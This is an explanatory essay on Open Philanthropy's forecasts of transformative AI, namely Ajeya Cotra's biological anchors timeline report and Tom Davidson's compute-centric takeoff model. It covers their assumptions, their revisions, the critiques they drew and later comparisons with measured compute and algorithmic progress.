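# Open Philanthropy's forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff speed, and their use in grantmaking

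## What the two reports set out to forecast, and for whom

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, is a large funder of research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2020 and 2023, two of its researchers published long reports forecasting very powerful AI. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated when it would arrive. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimated how many years would pass between AI that could do a fifth of the world's mental work and AI that could do all of it. Both forecasts are based on the amount of computation used to train an AI system, and Davidson builds directly on Cotra's framework.

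### The funder and its need for a forecast

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it wanted to advise many wealthy donors rather than chiefly Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped the two give away more than $4 billion. It has funded AI safety since 2015.

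A funder that divides its money among malaria, farm animals, pandemics and AI has to compare these causes, and the case for AI depends heavily on when it will affect society. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, argued that the case for spending on AI's risks is stronger the larger its effect on society and the sooner people feel it. Timing also affects which AI grants make sense, since a funder that expects the technology within fifteen years can guess which companies will build it.

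Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years, published his own forecast well before either report. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Without that belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. He thought surveys of AI researchers collected mostly off-the-cuff answers from people who might be unusually keen on the technology, or who might be overlooking how fast their own field was growing. He also thought that extrapolating computing power to the level of a human brain revealed little about what AI would be able to do. So he relied more on long technical discussions with three advisers, all friends of his, and conceded that a view based on so many undocumented conversations was unlikely to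 convince an outsider.

Cotra's report partly filled that gap. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, she told Daniel Filan that the threshold that mattered most to Open Philanthropy was whether someone could make a good case for a probability in the tens of percent of transformative AI within ten to twenty years. She called the question "decision relevant" and also "persuasion relevant", because Open Philanthropy wanted to bring other people into the field. She added that her colleagues had already been betting that the answer was yes before she did the work. The forecast therefore came from inside an organisation that had acted on the answer, which doesn't make her arithmetic wrong but is a reason to look closely at the inputs that rest on her judgement.

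Open Philanthropy's staff published several other studies around the same question. The main ones on the timing and effects of AI are these:

- 2016: Karnofsky on what counts as transformative AI, and why it might come within twenty years.
- 2020: Joe Carlsmith on how much computing power would match a human brain, an estimate that Cotra uses throughout.
- 2020: Cotra on when transformative AI will arrive.
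- 2021: Davidson on what the history of other technologies implies about AI timelines, leaving aside the technical details of AI.
- 2021: Davidson on whether AI could make the world economy grow ten times faster.
- 2023: Davidson on takeoff speed.

None of these forecasts is an official position. When Open Philanthropy compiled its staff's key writings on AI in October 2024, it said it had no "institutional view" on the subject because staff and grantees often disagree. Cotra's report opens with a notice that it is a work in progress, that it does not represent the institution's view, and that Open Philanthropy has not officially published it. In the note accompanying its release, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described the numbers as very much in flux, warned that the report might contain errors, and asked readers not to share the key charts on social media. Davidson's summary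 did appear on the organisation's website, but he distinguishes his model's results from his own beliefs and describes his own probabilities as "massively in flux".

These disclaimers understate the weight that Cotra's report came to carry.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called the timelines report the forecast he found most informative. Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that an "informal" document of 169 pages that was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding was in some sense fairly formal. The 2024 compilation lists the report first among the writings on timelines, four years after its release as a draft.

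### A date and a length of time

In this literature, a timeline is an estimate of when a stated level of AI will exist, usually given as a probability distribution over years. Davidson defines takeoff speed as the number of years between when AI could first readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and when it could first readily automate all of them, so a smaller number means a faster takeoff.

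Suppose two forecasters both expect full automation in 2045, but the first expects AI to reach the 20% mark in 2042 and the second in 2030. Their timelines for full automation match, but the first expects a three-year takeoff and the second a fifteen-year one. By Davidson's rough calculation, world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to human labour, so AI that could do a fifth of that work could add some $10 trillion a year. The second forecaster expects such AI to have existed for five years by 2035, while the first expects it to be seven years away, so they would give a government very different advice that year.

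In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives several reasons to care about the difference. A short takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also leaves less time to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and less time for the technology to spread beyond whoever has it first.

The date of full automation and the length of the takeoff are related. If the computation needed for full automation is held fixed, a faster takeoff goes with a later date, because the weaker systems that come first have done less to speed up research. But nobody knows how much computation is needed, and this uncertainty links a faster takeoff with an earlier date. If very capable AI takes little computation to train, it will tend to come early and the takeoff will tend to be short.

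Other writers measure takeoff differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, measures it from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Davidson's measure ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, because he thinks the bigger disagreement concerns the years before human-level AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Statisticians can measure output, but economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. Davidson admits that his 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, because a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could account for it, and 50% too high, because by then AI might already have transformed the economy.

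### Transformative AI and AGI

Cotra's target is transformative AI, or TAI. Karnofsky had introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted to sidestep arguments about whether a machine has feelings, or whether it can do everything a person can, and to point at the size of the consequences. Cotra made this more definite by tying it to growth. The world economy doubles roughly every 25 years, and with TAI it would double every two and a half. Davidson, describing her target in 2021, gave it as growth of about 20–30% a year, against the 3% of recent decades. (The figures agree only loosely: an economy growing at 20% takes nearly four years to double.)

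Cotra uses growth as her measure, but her model forecasts when somebody could afford the computation to train a single AI model that, with many copies working across the economy, would produce that acceleration, rather than forecasting growth itself. She told Filan that the acceleration might come sooner, if a collection of specialised systems produced it first, or later, if developers could afford the computation but lacked suitable training data.

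Davidson defines his target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he allows for AGI to consist of many systems working together. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. When a plumber fixes a leak, diagnosing it counts but turning the wrench does not. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so "20% of cognitive tasks" means tasks that account for 20% of those earnings.

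"Readily" means that it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that the AI can take on the task, and that they could finish those changes within a year if they made it a priority. If a model could handle an insurer's claims only after the insurer had spent three years rebuilding its records, claims handling would not yet count. If the rebuilding took eight months and paid for itself, claims handling would count from the day the model existed, even if no insurer used it. The world could therefore pass Davidson's 20% mark with little change in the economic statistics, and he concedes that the percentage will be hard to measure in practice.

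He also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task once it is good enough, but it can automate the task only when there are also enough computer chips to run the copies needed to replace the people who do it now. If humans write a billion emails a day, AI that writes excellent emails has not automated email until it can write more than a billion a day. AGI is defined by the tasks AI can perform and the endpoints of takeoff by the tasks it can automate, so full automation can come somewhat after the first AGI.

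This makes the dates in the two reports hard to compare. AI that did superb scientific research but could not manage a hotel might set off tenfold growth, and so meet Cotra's standard, years before anything met Davidson's. AGI could also exist while growth stayed ordinary, if regulators kept it out of most industries or a shortage of factories and machines held output down. On balance Davidson considers AGI the harder target, so he multiplies Cotra's central estimate of the computation required by ten. His model's median year of 2043 and her median of about 2050, which she gives in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, are therefore dates for different events. When Davidson gives both frameworks the same assumptions about what AGI would take to train, their results differ by ten years.

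### Effective compute and the premise behind it

Both authors measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP per second, which also appears in both reports, measures how fast a chip or a brain works. The totals are so large that the authors compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is one order of magnitude larger than a run of 10²⁵.

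Raw FLOP are a poor measure of progress over time, because researchers keep finding training methods that get more out of each operation. Davidson therefore works with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to 2020:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

For example, a company might spend $100 million (10⁸ dollars) on a training run, at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, using algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020. The physical computation is 10⁸ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ FLOP, and the effective compute is ten times that, or 10²⁶ FLOP. With 2020 algorithms and the same chips, the company would have to spend $1 billion to get an equally capable system. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets are interchangeable in this scheme, and a tenfold gain in any of them adds one order of magnitude to effective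 compute.

Cotra's calculation is much the same. She counts better algorithms as reducing the computation that the target requires, while Davidson counts them as adding to the computation that developers have, but this difference doesn't affect the forecast date.

Cotra and Davidson both have to assume that the target AI appears at a fixed amount of effective compute, meaning that some amount of computation, perhaps enormous, would have been enough to train it with the algorithms of 2020. In Davidson's version, the experts of 2020 would succeed if they had the necessary computing power and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. The amount they would need is the training requirement. *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's visual guide to Cotra's report, describes computation as a proxy for the harder question of when transformative AI will come. Cotra then asks how large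 the requirement is and when a developer will be able to afford it. Davidson adds a lower requirement, for AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and asks how long developers will take to get from the lower requirement to the higher one.

The assumption is strong because it treats every future idea in AI research as a way to reduce a compute requirement that was already finite in 2020. It rules out any idea that no amount of 2020-style training could replace. It also cannot be tested directly, because Davidson's central figure for AGI, 10³⁶ FLOP, is several hundred billion times the largest training run he knew of when he wrote. His report does not independently support the assumption, since he adopts it along with Cotra's framework and starts from her estimate of the training requirement. If her estimate is far too high or too low, his dates and takeoff speeds will be wrong too.

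## How the biological anchors report estimates a date

Cotra begins with the human brain, the only system known to do the kind of work that transformative AI would have to do. She estimates how much computation a brain performs and uses that to derive a range for the computation needed to train transformative AI.

### The training requirement

Cotra took her central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain from Carlsmith's study. She estimated that a machine built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", which is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For text, that amount is three or four words.

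That is the cost of running the model. To get the cost of training it, she multiplies:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

The number of data points depends on how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has. Extrapolating from the neural networks of 2020, Cotra expects about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Her scaling rule gives the number of data points as 1,700 × parameters^0.8, or about 7 × 10¹⁴.

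Horizon length is how long the model must act before it gets one useful piece of feedback. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback about once a second, while a model that works on a theorem for a year before being graded has a one-year horizon. The multiplication gives about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP with a one-second horizon and about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP with a one-year horizon. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

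Her case for long horizons rests on how slowly machines learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that uses language. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training for it might need feedback on the same scale. The case for shorter horizons is that human graders can reward early steps that tend to pay off later, developers can break long tasks into short ones, and some skills learned on short problems carry over to long ones. She considered three hypotheses, with short, medium and long horizons.

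Three further hypotheses use other biological quantities:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because existing models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.
- **Genome.** The model runs on as much computation as in the neural-network hypotheses but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. She doubted this one. If it were right, somebody could have trained a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person for a little over $2 million, and nobody had.
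- **Evolution.** About 10²¹ animals, each with roughly the nervous system of a tiny worm, computing since the first neurons appeared, come to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Hypothesis | Feedback arrives after | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | not specified | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
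| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | not specified | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not specified | none given | 10% |

(Epoch AI's guide gives the short and long horizons slightly different medians and swaps their weights. The table follows Cotra's own text.)

She adjusted the probabilities at both extremes. She ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the run that trained DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, because some company would probably have built transformative AI already. This raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. She also gave a 10% chance to even evolution's total computation being too little, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century. She pointed out that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than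 one second of evolution. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She gave an 80% chance that the compute implied by the long-horizon hypothesis, or less, would be enough, and said she could see how someone else might put it closer to a third.

### When a developer could afford it

The second half of the calculation extrapolates three trends. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, depending on the hypothesis, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based this ceiling on projects such as the Manhattan Project.

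The report assumes that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2025, when $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. With five years of better algorithms, that would be equivalent to about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. After 2025, cheaper computation, better algorithms and higher spending would together multiply this figure by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, developers would pass the median requirement for the short-horizon anchor in the mid-2030s and for the medium-horizon anchor around 2044.

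The full model, which uses whole distributions and caps on progress, gives probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 15% by 2036, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because of unforeseen bottlenecks, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found another route by then.

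The 15% probability by 2036 comes almost entirely from the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, since the others require far more compute than would be available by then. The part of the forecast that mattered most to Open Philanthropy therefore depended on the weights given to these two hypotheses.

### The 2022 revision

Two years later Cotra moved her own estimate forward by about a decade.

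| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | about 8% (model) | 15% |
| By 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| By 2050 | about 50% | 60% |

Cotra's top-ranked reason for shortening her timelines was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that automated most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then build the rest. Programming also suits short-horizon training, so human-like learning no longer looked necessary for the first transformative models. She gave explicit weight to the possibility of reaching them just by scaling up language models to about the size of a brain.

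Other changes were smaller. Commercial success could raise research investment above its old trend, a feedback effect that Davidson was then working out. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and AI systems had beaten some benchmarks sooner than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

Some evidence pointed toward longer timelines. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's parameters, not to their 0.8 power as Cotra had assumed, so a brain-sized model would need more data than she had allowed for. She had also expected companies to be selling language models more vigorously by then. She listed possible biases in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to revise too slowly. But most of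 her friends already believed in short timelines, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that hers were too long and almost none that they were too short.

Her timelines have since shortened again. In a later online exchange, she gave probabilities of roughly 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, though for a milestone well short of transformative AI. The 2020 model's probabilities for the same years were about 5% and 10%.

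### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, criticized the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that you can't infer anything about one from a figure for the other. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't mean AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected some new approach to make the calculations irrelevant. As a precedent, he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared brains with computers in the 1980s and, on Yudkowsky's reading, predicted human-level AI by 2010. That reading is disputed. Moravec expected a supercomputer with the brain's computing power before 2010, but elsewhere in the same book he put human equivalence forty years off, around 2028.

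Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions the report does not make. Cotra does not claim that developers will build transformative AI by brute force at brain scale. He argued that her method is better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it, because if training one enormous model would work, transformative AI should exist by the year somebody can afford to train that model, whether by that route or a cheaper one. I think this defends the method better than it defends Cotra's date, because she used 2050 as her median and an upper bound should be later than the median.

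In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offered a more modest defence, arguing that the calculation deserves some weight, though not a great deal, if human inventions usually come within a few orders of magnitude of nature's efficiency and computation drives AI progress fairly reliably.

The economist David Roodman, who reviewed the draft, questioned how Cotra averages the anchors. Her weighted mixture treats them as rival accounts, one of which is right. If they are instead several rough estimates of the same quantity, combining them should give a narrower distribution, with much less probability near 10²⁸ or 10⁴¹. The choice barely affects the median, because the lowest and highest anchors roughly offset each other, but it has a much larger effect on the chance of an early date.

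In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander publicised a problem raised by David Schneider-Joseph that he had not heard before. Cotra estimated how far machines lag behind brains by comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She arrived at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one, though she settled on one order of magnitude for the size of the model. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, yet Cotra counts algorithmic progress only from 2020. Someone who had made the same estimate in 2000, and halved the compute requirement every 2.5 years, would have reduced it about 250-fold by 2020.

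The inputs also depend a lot on personal judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, changed the values he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, its users don't admit that they start from intuition. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions.

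### The inputs against the record

In February 2026, Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He credited Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through scale, and noted that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had not come. But he thought Yudkowsky was basically right to argue that timelines should be shorter than Cotra's, because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better.

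To find what had gone wrong, Alexander compared the inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Physical computation for the largest runs had grown about 3.6 times a year, and algorithms had become about 3 times as efficient each year. Together these give growth of 10.7 times a year in effective compute. Cotra's long-run trends imply about 1.9 times for physical computation and 1.3 for algorithms, or 2.5 in all. (Alexander's text gives the expected total as 3.6, apparently a slip.)

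Suppose developers have to close a gap of ten orders of magnitude, a little less than the distance from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon median:

| Growth in effective compute | Per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends | 2.5× | 25 |
| Her trends, with measured physical growth | 4.7× | 15 |
| Her trends, with measured algorithmic growth | 5.6× | 13 |
| Both as measured | 10.7× | 10 |

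Starting from 2020, that is the difference between 2045 and 2030. A 2025 re-run of Davidson's model, whose original median was 2043, also gives about 2030 with the newer data. Alexander mainly blamed algorithmic progress, but physical computation accounts for nearly half of the shortfall in this example. The comparison is slightly unfair to Cotra on physical computation, since she expected spending to rise steeply until 2025 and then grow more slowly.

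Her algorithmic rate came mainly from one paper, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained leading image-recognition models until each matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012, and found that the 2019 model needed 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months over seven years. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI, which nobody has trained. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main component of the model. Using the paper's rate unaltered would have shortened the 25 years in the example only to about 20, so most of the error came from the paper's evidence rather than her adjustment. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and later research found much faster progress on hard tasks.

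A reader of the post-mortem suggested that social pressure had largely determined the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, some other input would have shifted to keep the date respectable. The reader noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it largely to thinking and conversation rather than to events. Alexander replied that she had little room to choose because hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed in 2020. The reader countered that she did have room, since her revision had changed about five other things. Neither can prove their case, though Cotra's own list of biases shows that she felt the pressure. In 2025, Yudkowsky made a related charge about the funder's influence.

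Cotra's spending forecast was her most accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. Rose Hadshar and the institute then put the superforecasters' median answers on hardware, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that this moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090. Even the superforecasters' high-end figure for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was about $70 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022, already more than the superforecasters' median for 2024, and that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high by that measure but far closer, and she made it two years before the tournament.

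Alexander also thought the record counted against Cotra's horizons, since AI could by then do tasks that take people hours and was still not transformative. But the horizons measure how long a model waits for feedback in training, not the length of task it can complete. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word now manage tasks lasting hours, which if anything favours Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis.

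Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year. Combined with Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical compute, that rate would close the gap of ten orders of magnitude in seven or eight years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, below the 4 × 10²⁶ that Cotra's assumptions allow for 2025. After six years of sixfold gains, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, half of her short-horizon median. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much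 of that research consists of experiments, and Cotra's model includes the cost of only the final training run.

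## How the takeoff model estimates a speed

Davidson treats takeoff as a distance covered at some speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap, meaning how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is four orders of magnitude (10,000 times), and he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. The speed is how many orders of magnitude the effective compute in the largest training run grows by each year. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the length of the takeoff in years.

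### The size of the gap

Nobody has trained either system, so Davidson has to estimate the gap from indirect evidence. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2. He guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a much smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher. Extrapolating to a brain ten times larger gives a gain of about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

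The brain comparison puts intelligence on a single scale, but machines are very good at some things and very bad at others. Davidson points out in his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that people may have automated more than 80% of the mental work of 1700, when most people farmed, with machines that are far from able to do the rest. AI might likewise automate the first 20% of today's tasks while being far from able to do the others. Horizon length could also widen the gap. If feedback every ten seconds is enough to train AI for the first 20% of tasks but the hardest ones need feedback over a month, that difference alone adds more than five orders of magnitude.

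On the other hand, the gap could be smaller because the parts of a job depend on each other, which makes it awkward to automate only a fifth of it. A company may not bother to use AI for any of a job until AI is nearly good enough to do all of it. Davidson's figure of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between largely unrelated estimates.

### From eight years to three

Davidson expects investment to jump once AI's economic value becomes obvious. He calls this point "wake-up" and assumes it comes when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. After wake-up, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. World spending on those chips doubles every three years. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every three years, and faster later on, while algorithmic efficiency doubles every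 2.2 years.

In the simplest calculation, the rising share of chips covers one of the four orders of magnitude. Everything else adds about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the remaining three take about eight years. If the gap were two orders of magnitude, takeoff would last two or three years.

Davidson then simulates the process in what he calls the Full Takeoff Model, which includes bottlenecks that the simple version ignores.

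| Version | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automating research | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |

The drop from 12 years to five comes from a standard economic model of automation. Suppose AI automates half the tasks in AI research. The researchers can all move to the other half, so output at least doubles. The AI can also do far more of its own half than people ever did, but this helps only up to a point, because the human half holds everything up. With Davidson's setting for that bottleneck, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies output by something between

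1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Research runs 1.25 to 2 times as fast at 20% automation, 2 to 8 times as fast at 50%, and 4 to 64 times as fast at 75%. Faster research raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks, which speeds up research again. Most of the acceleration comes late. At the median, algorithms double in efficiency every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about every ten weeks in the final year.

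The last drop, from five years to three, comes from uncertainty about the inputs. The simulations draw each input from a range and discard combinations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Discarding these tends to eliminate cases that pair a wide gap with a low training requirement, so the median gap shrinks to 3.3 orders of magnitude and takeoff shortens to about four years. In some draws, AI research is also easier to automate than other work, which shortens takeoff by another year.

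The 10th percentile for takeoff length is 0.8 years, and the 90th is 12.5 years in Davidson's results table and about 11 in his summary. The simulations' median date for full automation is 2043, with a 10% chance of a date before 2030 and a 20% chance of one after 2070. These results depend heavily on the training requirement, which Davidson ranks as the most important input for takeoff speed. When he lowers its median from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff falls to 1.7 years and the median date for full automation moves to late 2033.

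His own forecast has the same three-year median but a wider spread, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He gives more weight to very short takeoffs because capabilities might jump suddenly, and he lengthens the rest by about 30% to allow for delays such as gathering training data. These numbers describe what AI could do. He expects its actual use to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95% over about ten years, if the AI does what people want.

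Davidson also thinks that less than a year will separate AGI from superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks. He reasons that human researchers already double the efficiency of algorithms about once a year, and that AGI would multiply the research labour more than tenfold, so the next doubling might take a month. (Elsewhere in the model he assumes a slower historical rate of one doubling every 2.5 years.) Slow experiments and training runs that last months could hold the process back. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, a later paper on the same feedback loop, gives his view some support. It estimates that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which is roughly the condition for the loop to keep accelerating.

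### Changing the inputs

Epoch AI wrote the code for the model and put it on a public website, described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. A user can set the training requirement (10³⁶ FLOP by default), the gap (10⁴), the wake-up point (6% of tasks) and many other inputs, such as how fast investment grows and how much progress it produces. The site graphs the main quantities and summarises the results in tables. The default run reaches full automation around 2040, slightly before the simulations' median of 2043. It assumes that developers can make up for less training compute by using more compute when they run the AI, which Davidson estimates brings full automation forward by about five years.

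Changing some inputs has surprising effects. Suppose you decide that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than you thought, but your view of the easiest 20% hasn't changed. You would raise the training requirement to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap to 10⁷. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, though it ought not to move, since the requirement for 20% automation is still 10³² FLOP.

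A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found the reason in the code. The program takes the seventh root of the gap, then divides the training requirement by the fourth power of that root to get the threshold for 50% automation, by the seventh power for 20%, and by the 9.5th power for 5%. Widening the gap above 20% therefore also spreads out the thresholds below 20%. The table gives each threshold as a power of ten, so 32 means 10³² FLOP.

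| Share of tasks AI can perform | Default | Harder AGI, same 20% level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 39 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35 |
| 20% | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 |

The requirement for 5% automation falls more than tenfold, from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the requirement for wake-up, at 6% automation, falls with it.

Davidson partly defends this curve by arguing that if tasks are spread out above the 20% level, they may well be spread out below it too. But he chose it partly for convenience, and it conflicts with his own belief that the distance from 1% to 20% is at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. The default makes it at most half as large. When the critic changed the code to fit Davidson's belief, full automation came a little over two years sooner. That error is modest for a forecast with a range of decades, but a user who trusted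 the site would have no way of noticing it.

Another reviewer gave Davidson five arguments for later dates. One is about how much adding researchers speeds up research, since they partly duplicate each other's work. The default exponent is 0.7, so doubling the researchers makes progress 2^0.7 times as fast, an increase of about 60%. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling them would add only 7%, and the default run would reach full automation about five years later. Davidson ranks this input third in importance for takeoff speed, behind the training requirement and the gap.

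### Whether a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner

Davidson's rule is that, with the difficulty of AGI held fixed, a slower takeoff means AGI comes earlier. When he varies the gap in the model, making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years. He says the rule should hold even for people who reject the compute-centric approach.

The critic objected that the lesson assumes you can change takeoff speed without changing anything else. If companies run into serious obstacles after AI has automated the first 20% of tasks, that is a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but the same obstacles would also make it harder for AI to replace people in research, and they might leave little demand for models that are expensive to run. The critic modeled all of this by widening the gap to 10⁷, tightening the research bottleneck and removing the option of longer thinking, while keeping the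 training requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP. These changes made takeoff slower and AGI later.

The objection is sound. Davidson's rule describes the effect of changing one input to the model, but evidence about the real world usually affects several. His claim that takeoff will last more than ten years only if AGI is very hard to develop, needing perhaps 10³⁸ FLOP, has a similar weakness. The model has no input for data, and a shortage of good training data could stall AI for years after the 20% mark even if the compute requirement were low.

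### The 2025 re-run

The 2025 re-run of the model made two changes. It raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, in line with Epoch AI's measurements, and it lowered the training requirement for full automation to 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure. The new requirement is based on a guess that the best models of late 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The re-run used Davidson's curve to extrapolate from that point to full automation.

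| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The headline forecast is about 2030, because the author also considered slower scenarios in which money and energy run short.

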